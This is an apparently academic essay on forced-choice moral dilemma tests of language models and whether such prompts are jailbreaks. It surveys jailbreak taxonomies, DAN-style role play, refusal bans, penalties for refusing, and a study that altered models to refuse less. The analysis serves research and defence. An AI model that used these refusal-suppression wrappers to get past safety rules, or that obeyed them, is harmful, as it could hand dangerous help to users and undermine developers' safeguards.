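Researchers agree that forced choice affects the values they measure, but not on the direction. *GYROval* reviews the dispute:

- Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers became close to random after they corrected for the order and labels of the options. On that evidence, forced choice can create the appearance of values where there are few.
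- Kabir and colleagues found that cultural effects became stronger when models no longer had to choose from a closed list, which suggests that forced choice can hide values.
- Moore and colleagues found models relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open questions.
- Spot checks for a benchmark called CDEval found that five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 were balanced, so a forced choice would have imposed a side on them.

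These findings may not contradict one another, because the studies used different questions and measures. A forced choice can make an undecided model look committed, while crude options hide views that another model would express in its own words. Testers therefore have to ask the same dilemmas with both forced choices and open-ended answers, because no standard adjustment can correct for the effect of forced choice.

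*GYROval* uses forced choice but recommends caution about absolute scores. Across its 224 scenarios, the ranking of the 20 models was fairly stable when the topic or the model's position in the story changed. The ranking of the 11 models also tested in Russian and at a second temperature was fairly stable too. But scores moved by more than 20% of the scale in some comparisons. A claim that one model leans further than another may therefore be safer than a claim about how far either leans.

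*GYROval* did not reverse the options in its main test. A simple check of the wording could identify the answer that raised the score in 141 scenarios, and that answer came second in 129 of them. A model that habitually picked the second option would therefore score high under every condition, which would also make the ranking look stable, so comparing models still requires reversing the options.

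### What a tester may claim

The evidence favours different readings for different answers. GPT-6 Luna's refusal to save its server held across 48 versions, which is hard to explain if the prompt created it. Llama 2 7B's choice of B under a ban clearly came from the prompt. A tester who hasn't run the checks can defend only the cautious reading for most close dilemmas and for answers from a model that someone has altered to refuse less.

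Even an answer that passes every check shows only that the model's choice is stable, not why the model made it. Himmelreich points out that people who give "utilitarian" answers to trolley problems may do so out of self-centred or even antisocial attitudes rather than impartial concern for everyone. A stable answer also doesn't show that training had hidden the preference, since a model may hedge because its developer asked for balance, because the question was vague or because neither option was much more likely than the other.

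| What the tester has found | What the tester may claim | What the tester may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| One forced prompt, repeated many times | "This version chose the switch in 95 of 100 replies to this prompt on this date." | "The model believes in throwing the switch." |
| The same choice after rewording and reversing the options | "When it has to choose, the model favours the switch across these wordings and both orders." | "The model would favour the switch if it were free to hedge." |
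| The same choice without the ban, in free text, in neutral roles and on several days | "The model has a stable tendency to recommend throwing the switch in cases like these." | "The model is a utilitarian", or "It would throw a real switch." |
| Hedging by default and a stable choice when forced | "The model doesn't volunteer a choice, but makes a consistent one when required." | "The prompt revealed what its developer was hiding." |
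| Different choices under equivalent prompts | "The answer depends on how the tester asks." | "The model's real answer is the one it gave under the most pressure." |

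## Deciding whether the setup is a jailbreak

Even when a tester claims only what the evidence supports, critics may object that the prompt was a jailbreak. Some researchers define jailbreaks by the form of the prompt, others by its function or its outcome. A three-part trolley prompt can be a jailbreak by form and function but not by outcome.

| Definition | A prompt is a jailbreak if | Is the three-part trolley prompt one? |
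|---|---|---|
| Form | It resembles known jailbreaks | Yes |
| Function | It displaces a default that the developer intended | Yes, if the model would otherwise hedge or refuse |
| Outcome | It produces content that the rules disallow | No |

### Form, function and outcome

Defining jailbreaks by the form of the prompt suits people who build detectors, since a detector may have to judge a prompt before the model has replied. *BELLS-O* (2026) tests whether supervision systems can spot jailbreak techniques, not whether the techniques make a particular model misbehave. Its list of techniques includes role-play, appeals to authority and obedience, and hypothetical framing. Read literally, the list covers even a plainly worded trolley problem, because every trolley problem is hypothetical.

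Recent jailbreaks still combine a role with a penalty for refusing. *Blind Compliance* (2026) examines a widely discussed one that gives the model a persona in a romantic relationship with the user and treats refusal as a betrayal. The paper interprets this as coercive control, in which one partner dominates the other. A dilemma prompt that threatened the model with the user's disappointment would have a similar form, whatever the request.

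Some definitions classify a prompt by what it gets around. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives two definitions of this kind. One describes jailbreaking as getting around the "limitations and restrictions" on a model, which could include a habit of not taking sides. The other mentions only safety and moderation features, which probably don't include that habit. Much of the disagreement about forced dilemma answers arises because people have different definitions in mind.

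Some definitions of a jailbreak depend on what the model produces. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, an attacker takes a harmful prompt *P* that the model *M* would normally refuse and rewrites it as *T*(*P*). The attack succeeds if a judge decides that the reply *M*(*T*(*P*)) fulfils the malicious intent of *P*. An ordinary trolley problem can't meet this definition because it doesn't start from a harmful *P*.

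Researchers who judge jailbreaks by outcome still use different standards. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) requires a reply that is relevant to the harmful request and offers detailed, accurate guidance, so a reply that only avoids refusing doesn't count. *CourtGuard* (2026) compares the benchmark HarmBench, which requires an unambiguous instance of the harmful behaviour, with JailJudge, which counts any response that breaks its policy rules. Answering a trolley problem with "I would throw the switch" wouldn't count as a jailbreak under any of these standards.

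A benchmark can also measure jailbreaks differently from how it defines them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt written to bypass safeguards and obtain outputs that the system would normally refuse. Taken alone, the second half of that definition would cover a verdict on a trolley problem from a model that usually refuses to give one. But the benchmark counts only responses that violate a safety standard in one of eleven categories, including violent crime, hate and privacy.

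Maple and colleagues put the same 264 requests to eight openly available models, first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. They call the difference the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe responses at baseline − share of safe responses under attack

Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. In the worked example, by contrast, a three-part prompt raised the commitment rate on harmless dilemmas from 30% to 90%. All the responses are safe in both conditions, so the resilience gap is 100% − 100% = 0, and a jailbreak benchmark would not detect the large change in the model's behaviour.

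### How the taxonomies code the three parts

Taxonomies of jailbreaks help define "resembling a known jailbreak" more precisely. Here is how the role, the ban on refusal and the penalty would be classified under five of them. Some matches are approximate because the taxonomies were not written for dilemma tests.

| Taxonomy | Role | Ban on refusal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2023) | Character role play | No pattern of its own | No pattern of its own |
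| Shen and colleagues (2023) | Turning the model into another character | Closest to "mandatory answer" | No named strategy |
| *JailbreakLens* (2024) | Subject characteristic | Output constraint | No clear place |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) | Role play | Refusal suppression | Manipulative and coercive persuasion |
| McHugh (2026) | Alignment bypass, if it serves to change refusals | Alignment bypass | Alignment bypass |

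Taxonomies from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest, because they describe prompts written for ChatGPT in its first year or so. Liu and colleagues collected 78 jailbreak prompts from a website and sorted them into ten patterns of three types. "Pretending" changes the setting of the conversation, for instance through role-play or a supposed experiment. "Attention shifting" turns the question into a different task, such as translating or continuing a text. In "privilege escalation", the user tells the model that it has special permissions or no longer has restrictions. A prompt could belong to more than one type. Pretending appeared in 97% of the prompts, privilege escalation in 18% and attention shifting in 6%.

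Under this scheme, the three-part trolley prompt counts as character role play, as does any request to play a character. Nearly every jailbreak in the collection involved some kind of pretending, but pretending is still a poor sign of a jailbreak if it is also common in ordinary prompts.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared jailbreaks with ordinary prompts in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and websites, and in public datasets, and counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying mostly on how the platforms' users had labelled them. Three people then checked a sample of 400 and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks. The jailbreaks were about one and a half times as long as the other prompts, but most were close in meaning to ordinary prompts about games and stories, many of which also asked ChatGPT to play a character. Shen and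 colleagues warn that this similarity makes jailbreaks hard to detect by meaning.

They also grouped similar jailbreaks and described the strategies of the largest groups. Prompts in the earliest group, built around DAN, tell ChatGPT to play a character and keep repeating that the character need not follow the rules. The most typical prompt in this group also deducts tokens for refusals, but they don't mention the penalty when describing the strategy. A later group adds a "mandatory answer", telling the model to make something up if it doesn't know. This differs slightly from a ban on refusal, but both leave the model no way to decline.

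Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, divided jailbreaks into eight components instead of sorting whole prompts: a scene, a description of the character, the task, the expected output, constraints on the output, sample dialogue, reminders, and a slot for the question. Their distinction between expected output and constraints is useful for dilemma tests. "Reply with A or B only" specifies an expected output, while "You must not refuse" is a constraint. Feng and colleagues treat constraints separately because they use the model's tendency to follow instructions to break through its defences. But Epifantsev and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions that demanding a single letter can suppress refusals too.

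Among the character role-play prompts, 208 of 530 coded sentences described the character, while 33 constrained the output, such as by banning refusals. In a case study with GPT-3.5, a security expert took a successful template and deleted or replaced one component at a time. Changing the character description weakened the template far more than changing anything else, and the same was true of some other templates. The names of famous personas such as DAN tended to appear in prompts that the model fully refused, so resembling a known jailbreak had become a disadvantage.

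Feng and colleagues also rate replies on a four-level scale from full refusal to full compliance. The two refusal levels involve declining to help with a harmful question, and the two compliance levels involve producing unauthorised content. A forced dilemma answer such as "I would throw the switch" does neither, so it does not fit any of the four levels.

### Did a better taxonomy improve detection?

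*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy to help detect jailbreaks. It groups techniques into seven families by how they get past a model's safeguards: impersonation, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals and data poisoning. In the trolley prompt, the role play is a form of impersonation, the refusal suppression sets up conflicting goals, and the threat is coercive persuasion. A prompt that mentions academic research might also match the taxonomy's entry for "benign context framing", even if the research is real.

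The data came from 48 master's students, who each spent two hours attacking Minerva 7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They produced 1,364 conversations, and the attack succeeded in 185 of them. About half of the conversations used impersonation, and 15% of those succeeded, compared with 6% of those that used no technique. Most conversations combined techniques, so these rates don't isolate the effect of any one technique.

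Giarrusso and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. It detected 65.9% of the attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. Adding the taxonomy corrected 13 misses and introduced 2 new ones, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques, and identified only about a quarter of the technique families present even with the taxonomy.

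All 91 conversations in the test were attacks, so a detector that called every prompt a jailbreak would have scored 100%. We can't tell whether the taxonomy helped GPT-5 distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts or just made it flag more prompts. Testing this would require including harmless role-play and forced-choice dilemmas.

One of the students' tasks was to make the model break arbitrary restrictions in its system prompt. In the main study, Giarrusso and colleagues counted success as a jailbreak, whether or not the output was harmful. But they excluded these attacks from the detection test because they considered it subjective to judge whether the user's intent was malicious. The same difficulty arises when a user forces a chatbot to give a verdict on a trolley problem.

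### Separating the bypass from the request

The seven-component scheme in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) handles a harmless dilemma best, although it was written mainly for attacks on AI agents. Two components matter most for a chatbot. "Privilege escalation" is whatever changes what the model is willing or able to do, and the "payload" is what the attacker wants done.

McHugh splits privilege escalation into two kinds that earlier work often conflated. Alignment bypass overcomes a model's training to refuse or the constraints in its system prompt. Capability abuse makes an agent misuse permissions it already has, such as access to someone's email, and needs no change in its refusals. McHugh labels each fragment of a prompt by its purpose, as alignment bypass if it is meant to change refusal behaviour and as capability abuse if it is meant to steer tools or permissions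 the agent already has.

The ban on refusal in a trolley prompt is therefore an alignment bypass, and so is the penalty, since it exists to stop the model from declining. The signal-controller role is also a bypass if the tester added it for that purpose, but it may just be part of the story. The payload is a request to choose between two tracks, which is unlike McHugh's examples of stealing data, running unauthorised actions and producing harmful text. The prompt combines a method for getting past refusals with a harmless request, and describing it that way is more informative than labelling it "jailbreak" or "not a jailbreak".

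Capability abuse becomes relevant if the tester gives the model tools. Suppose a model with access to a company's real email account has to decide whether to expose a colleague's misconduct, and the prompt pushes it to send an email doing so. The model might not have refused anyway, so there may be no alignment bypass, but the prompt could still make it misuse its access.

Nobody has yet shown that coders apply McHugh's definitions consistently. Two coders could easily disagree about whether a role is meant to change whether the chatbot refuses or to make the scenario vivid. The tester at least knows why each sentence is in the prompt and can explain this when publishing the prompt.

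### A trolley study that calls its own method jailbreaking

Some researchers apply the word "jailbreak" to their own dilemma tests. Oh and Demberg used it for an instruction not to begin a reply with "I". Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used it for a more drastic step in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024).

"Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems" adapted the Moral Machine into 460 scenarios, translated them into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models. The models had to choose between people who differed in age, sex, fitness or social status, between larger and smaller groups, and between humans and pets. Refusals were a serious obstacle, with GPT-3 refusing 12.1% of the time and newer models refusing significantly more often. The models usually gave definite answers about saving humans over pets or more lives over fewer, but avoided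 sensitive comparisons such as those between men and women.

To get more answers, Jin and colleagues wrote the beginning of the reply for the model to complete. They also modified four small, openly available models to refuse less, which they call jailbreaking. They think that reducing refusals reveals the models' underlying preferences. They also wanted to check whether a jailbroken model keeps the same moral preferences or becomes more biased about gender or social status. That check is relevant to anyone worried about jailbreaks, because people do use modified models.

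The modified models refused less often on all six kinds of comparison, but they still refused sometimes. The modification worked best on Llama 3.1 8B. Jin and colleagues also report that the models' answers came closer to people's.

They measured closeness as a distance, much as Kim and colleagues did, but with six preferences instead of nine. The distance runs from 0 (perfect agreement) to √6 (about 2.45). Before the modification, the four models scored between 0.75 and 0.96. A lower score afterwards doesn't necessarily mean that the models had been hiding humanlike values. Suppose people spare the woman 60% of the time and a model does so 85% of the time. If the modification only made the model choose more randomly, its rate might drop to 70%, which is closer to the human rate. The preferences before and after the modification also come from different sets of scenarios, because the modified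 models answered some that the originals had refused.

This study is a jailbreak by function, since its purpose was to get past refusals that came from safety training. A definition based on outcome would exclude it, because nobody can do anything dangerous with a statistic about which pedestrian a model would spare. The study also hardly resembles DAN, since it uses no character, ban or threat. Definitions that cover only prompts also exclude changes to the model itself. Maple and colleagues, for instance, exclude attacks that alter a model's weights, the numbers set by training.

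The refusals about gender also suggest that dilemma tests may override more than a norm of neutrality. A model that won't choose between a man and a woman may be avoiding discrimination as well as declining to take sides, so its refusal could be closer to a safety rule than its hedging on the original trolley problem is.

### The argument that it is only a survey

Many researchers would reject the word "jailbreak" for a dilemma test. Forced choice is an ordinary survey method. The Political Compass Test and *Absurd Trolley Problems* both force a choice, and nobody would call that jailbreaking the people who answer. Choosing a side in a hypothetical story doesn't hurt anyone or give anyone the means to do so. And if OpenAI lets users override a model's neutrality, a user who does so is using the product as intended.

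This is a strong argument for forced choice and a plain ban on hedging, but a weaker one for the penalty. A survey may require an answer, but it doesn't normally tell respondents that a stranger will die if they skip a question, and an ethics board would probably object to one that did. Even if a chatbot can't feel distress, the comparison with ordinary surveys doesn't support using the penalty.

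The best reply to the argument is that a prompt that stops a model from declining a trolley problem may also stop it from declining to help with a crime. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied this kind of wording in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four role-play "wrappers", each with a persona, a scenario, and a final part containing the task, rules and output instructions. They tested all eight combinations of these three components with harmful requests and with harmless requests on the same topics and in the same form.

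Ordinary role-play instructions could turn a refusal into compliance even though the harmful request wasn't hidden. The components also interacted, so one that had little effect alone could have a large effect alongside the others. A tester who finds that a penalty barely changes a trolley answer therefore can't assume that it would be harmless in a different prompt.

Chowdhury and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity for harmful and harmless requests. When the wrapper worked, the difference remained strong while the model processed the request but weakened just before it began its answer. Reversing some of the internal changes that came with the role-play restored refusals. These results support the reply by showing that a wrapper can interfere with refusal itself. But if the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, developers may be able to preserve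 refusals of harmful requests without making models refuse the survey researcher's harmless role-play.

The reply takes two forms, which call for different precautions. The first is that if a developer rewarded a model for giving in to threats about trolley problems, the model might start giving in to threats elsewhere, much as training on insecure code makes models behave badly in unrelated conversations. Running a test doesn't train the model, so this concern applies to developers and to anyone who might use the test data for training.

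Publishing a dilemma prompt can also help people jailbreak chatbots. Liu and colleagues define a jailbreak prompt as a general template into which the user inserts a question, and a dilemma prompt can serve as one if someone replaces the trolley with a harmful request. Simple role-play instructions and bans on avoiding the question are so widely known that publishing them adds little. If a tester has developed unusual wording that also defeats safety refusals, it would be better to follow Maple and colleagues, who withhold their exact prompts but keep the evidence for trusted researchers and auditors to examine. That lets them check the results without making the template public.

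The reply is a good reason to handle some prompts carefully, but it doesn't make the answer to a trolley problem harmful. If "jailbreak" covers both a survey and a successful request for weapons instructions, the term doesn't much help people decide what to block.

### A decision procedure

A tester, reviewer or provider can settle most cases with four questions.

1. **Which default does the prompt displace?** Compare the replies with the baseline. If the model already chooses an option when asked plainly, the added wording has displaced very little. Supposedly forbidden questions need the same check. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 44% of the questions that Shen and colleagues had drawn up from OpenAI's forbidden uses.
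2. **Is the default a safety rule or a norm of neutrality?** A safety rule exists to prevent harm, such as help with violence. A norm of neutrality keeps the model from pushing its views on people who didn't ask for them.
3. **May the person prompting change it?** OpenAI lets users change some defaults but not its hard rules. The company that deploys the model may add restrictions of its own.
4. **What does the output enable?** Chua, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, distinguish responses that give actionable help from those that only analyse the ethics. If a reply helps someone cause harm, the dilemma contained a harmful request, whatever else it contained.

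A prompt is best called a jailbreak if it is meant to get past a safety rule or any other restriction that the person prompting has no right to change. The fourth question then shows how serious the jailbreak is. If the prompt overrides only a norm of neutrality that the person is allowed to change, "forced-choice test" or "forced-compliance test" is a more accurate name.

This rule is closer to a definition by function than to one by outcome because it includes attacks that fail. A provider needs to know that someone tried to get weapons instructions even if the model refused. But unlike the broadest definitions by function, the rule doesn't treat every change to the model's default behavior as a jailbreak, so it excludes requests such as asking for a reply in the voice of a pirate.

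| | Plain survey question | Three-part trolley prompt | Dilemma hiding a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default displaced | Hedging, if the model hedges at all | Hedging or refusal | Refusal of the hidden request |
| Kind of default | Neutrality | Neutrality | Safety rule |
| May the person change it? | Yes | Usually | No |
| What the output enables | Nothing harmful | Nothing harmful | Whatever the hidden request was for |
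| Resembles known jailbreaks? | Barely | Strongly | Not necessarily |
| Verdict | Not a jailbreak | Usually not a jailbreak | Jailbreak |

A plain survey question such as "Would you throw the switch? Reply A or B" at most stops the chatbot from hedging, and nothing in the answer is dangerous. OpenAI expects users to change this kind of default by asking explicitly, as this user does by asking for a choice.

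The three-part trolley prompt displaces the same norm as the plain question and produces the same kind of answer, although the role, the ban and the penalty make it look like a jailbreak. Whether the user may apply this much pressure depends on the developer. OpenAI's scheme allows an explicit instruction to choose, but a threat to delete Claude comes closer to the pressure that Anthropic wants Claude to resist. Anyone testing Claude therefore has an extra reason to leave out the penalty or explain why the test needs it.

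Whether a prompt counts as a jailbreak can also depend on the setting. If a school instructs its tutoring chatbot to discuss moral dilemmas without taking sides, a pupil who uses the three-part prompt to get a verdict has bypassed the school's restriction. That is a jailbreak, though a harmless one, like the students' attacks on arbitrary restrictions in Minerva's system prompt. A researcher who writes the system prompt for a private test is in a different position, because they decide whether to include such a restriction.

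The content of the dilemma also matters. If the two people on the tracks differ only in race, the model may refuse to choose because of a rule against discrimination, so the tester should check the developer's rules before concluding that the model is just staying neutral. Studying bias can still be a good reason to ask, but the tester should describe the study as a test of a safety rule and report the answers without promoting prejudice.

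Chua and colleagues show that moral dilemmas can themselves draw disallowed content out of models. In these cases, the moral question is a pretext for a request that the model would otherwise refuse. Discussing whether it could ever be right to help is ordinary ethics, but providing the help breaks a safety rule that the user has no authority to lift.

A dilemma can hide a dangerous request without a threat, a ban on refusal or a famous persona. A reviewer who looked only for those features would flag a harmless trolley prompt that has them and miss the dangerous dilemma. The hidden request is easier to find if the reviewer removes the story and asks what the model would have to provide to comply, which for the trolley problem is one word.

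### The cost of each mistake

Classifying too many prompts as jailbreaks harms people with legitimate reasons to use role-play, including novelists, teachers and researchers. Maple and colleagues warn that developers may train a system to reject prompts that look like jailbreaks, even when they are harmless. Three of the five larger models they tested gave fewer unsafe responses to requests rewritten as attacks than to the same requests in their original form. These models may have been reacting to the form of the attacks, but they may also have failed to understand the rewritten requests or been robust to the attacks, or the judge may have made mistakes.

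This kind of caution also distorts the results of a dilemma test. If a model refuses because the prompt looks like DAN, the tester may record the refusal as a moral objection to throwing the switch. Such caution may be why Llama 2 stopped complying when Röttger and colleagues added threats to a political questionnaire.

Because most prompts are not jailbreaks, even a low false-alarm rate can flag many harmless ones. Suppose a detector catches 78% of jailbreaks, as GPT-5 did with the taxonomy, and wrongly flags 5% of other prompts, a figure invented for this example. In Shen and colleagues' collection, where 9% of prompts were jailbreaks, it would flag about 1,096 jailbreaks and 687 harmless prompts. If only one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, it would flag 78 jailbreaks and 4,995 harmless prompts out of 100,000, so blocking every flagged prompt would stop about 64 harmless ones for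 each jailbreak.

Missing an attack can be much worse in a single case than blocking a harmless prompt. Maple and colleagues found the largest increases in unsafe responses for violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. Responses about child sexual exploitation, which were rarely unsafe at baseline, also became unsafe more often under attack. One detailed answer in these categories could do harm that good answers to any number of trolley problems would not offset. Giarrusso and colleagues accordingly treat missed attacks as a more serious error than unnecessary blocking.

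That ranking makes sense where the output could help someone hurt people, but it makes little sense for a question whose only possible answers are "throw the switch" and "leave it alone", because there is no attack to miss. So a provider can accept many false alarms about weapons but very few about hypothetical dilemmas. This requires a filter based on what the reply would provide as well as how the prompt looks, and it will still make mistakes when a request is well hidden in a dilemma.

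Mislabelling also causes problems in research. Counting forced trolley answers as successful jailbreaks makes a model look less safe than it is, as does including requests that break no rule in a benchmark. If a paper calls a disguised harmful request a "moral survey", readers may not realise it is an attack and may copy the method without the precautions it needs.
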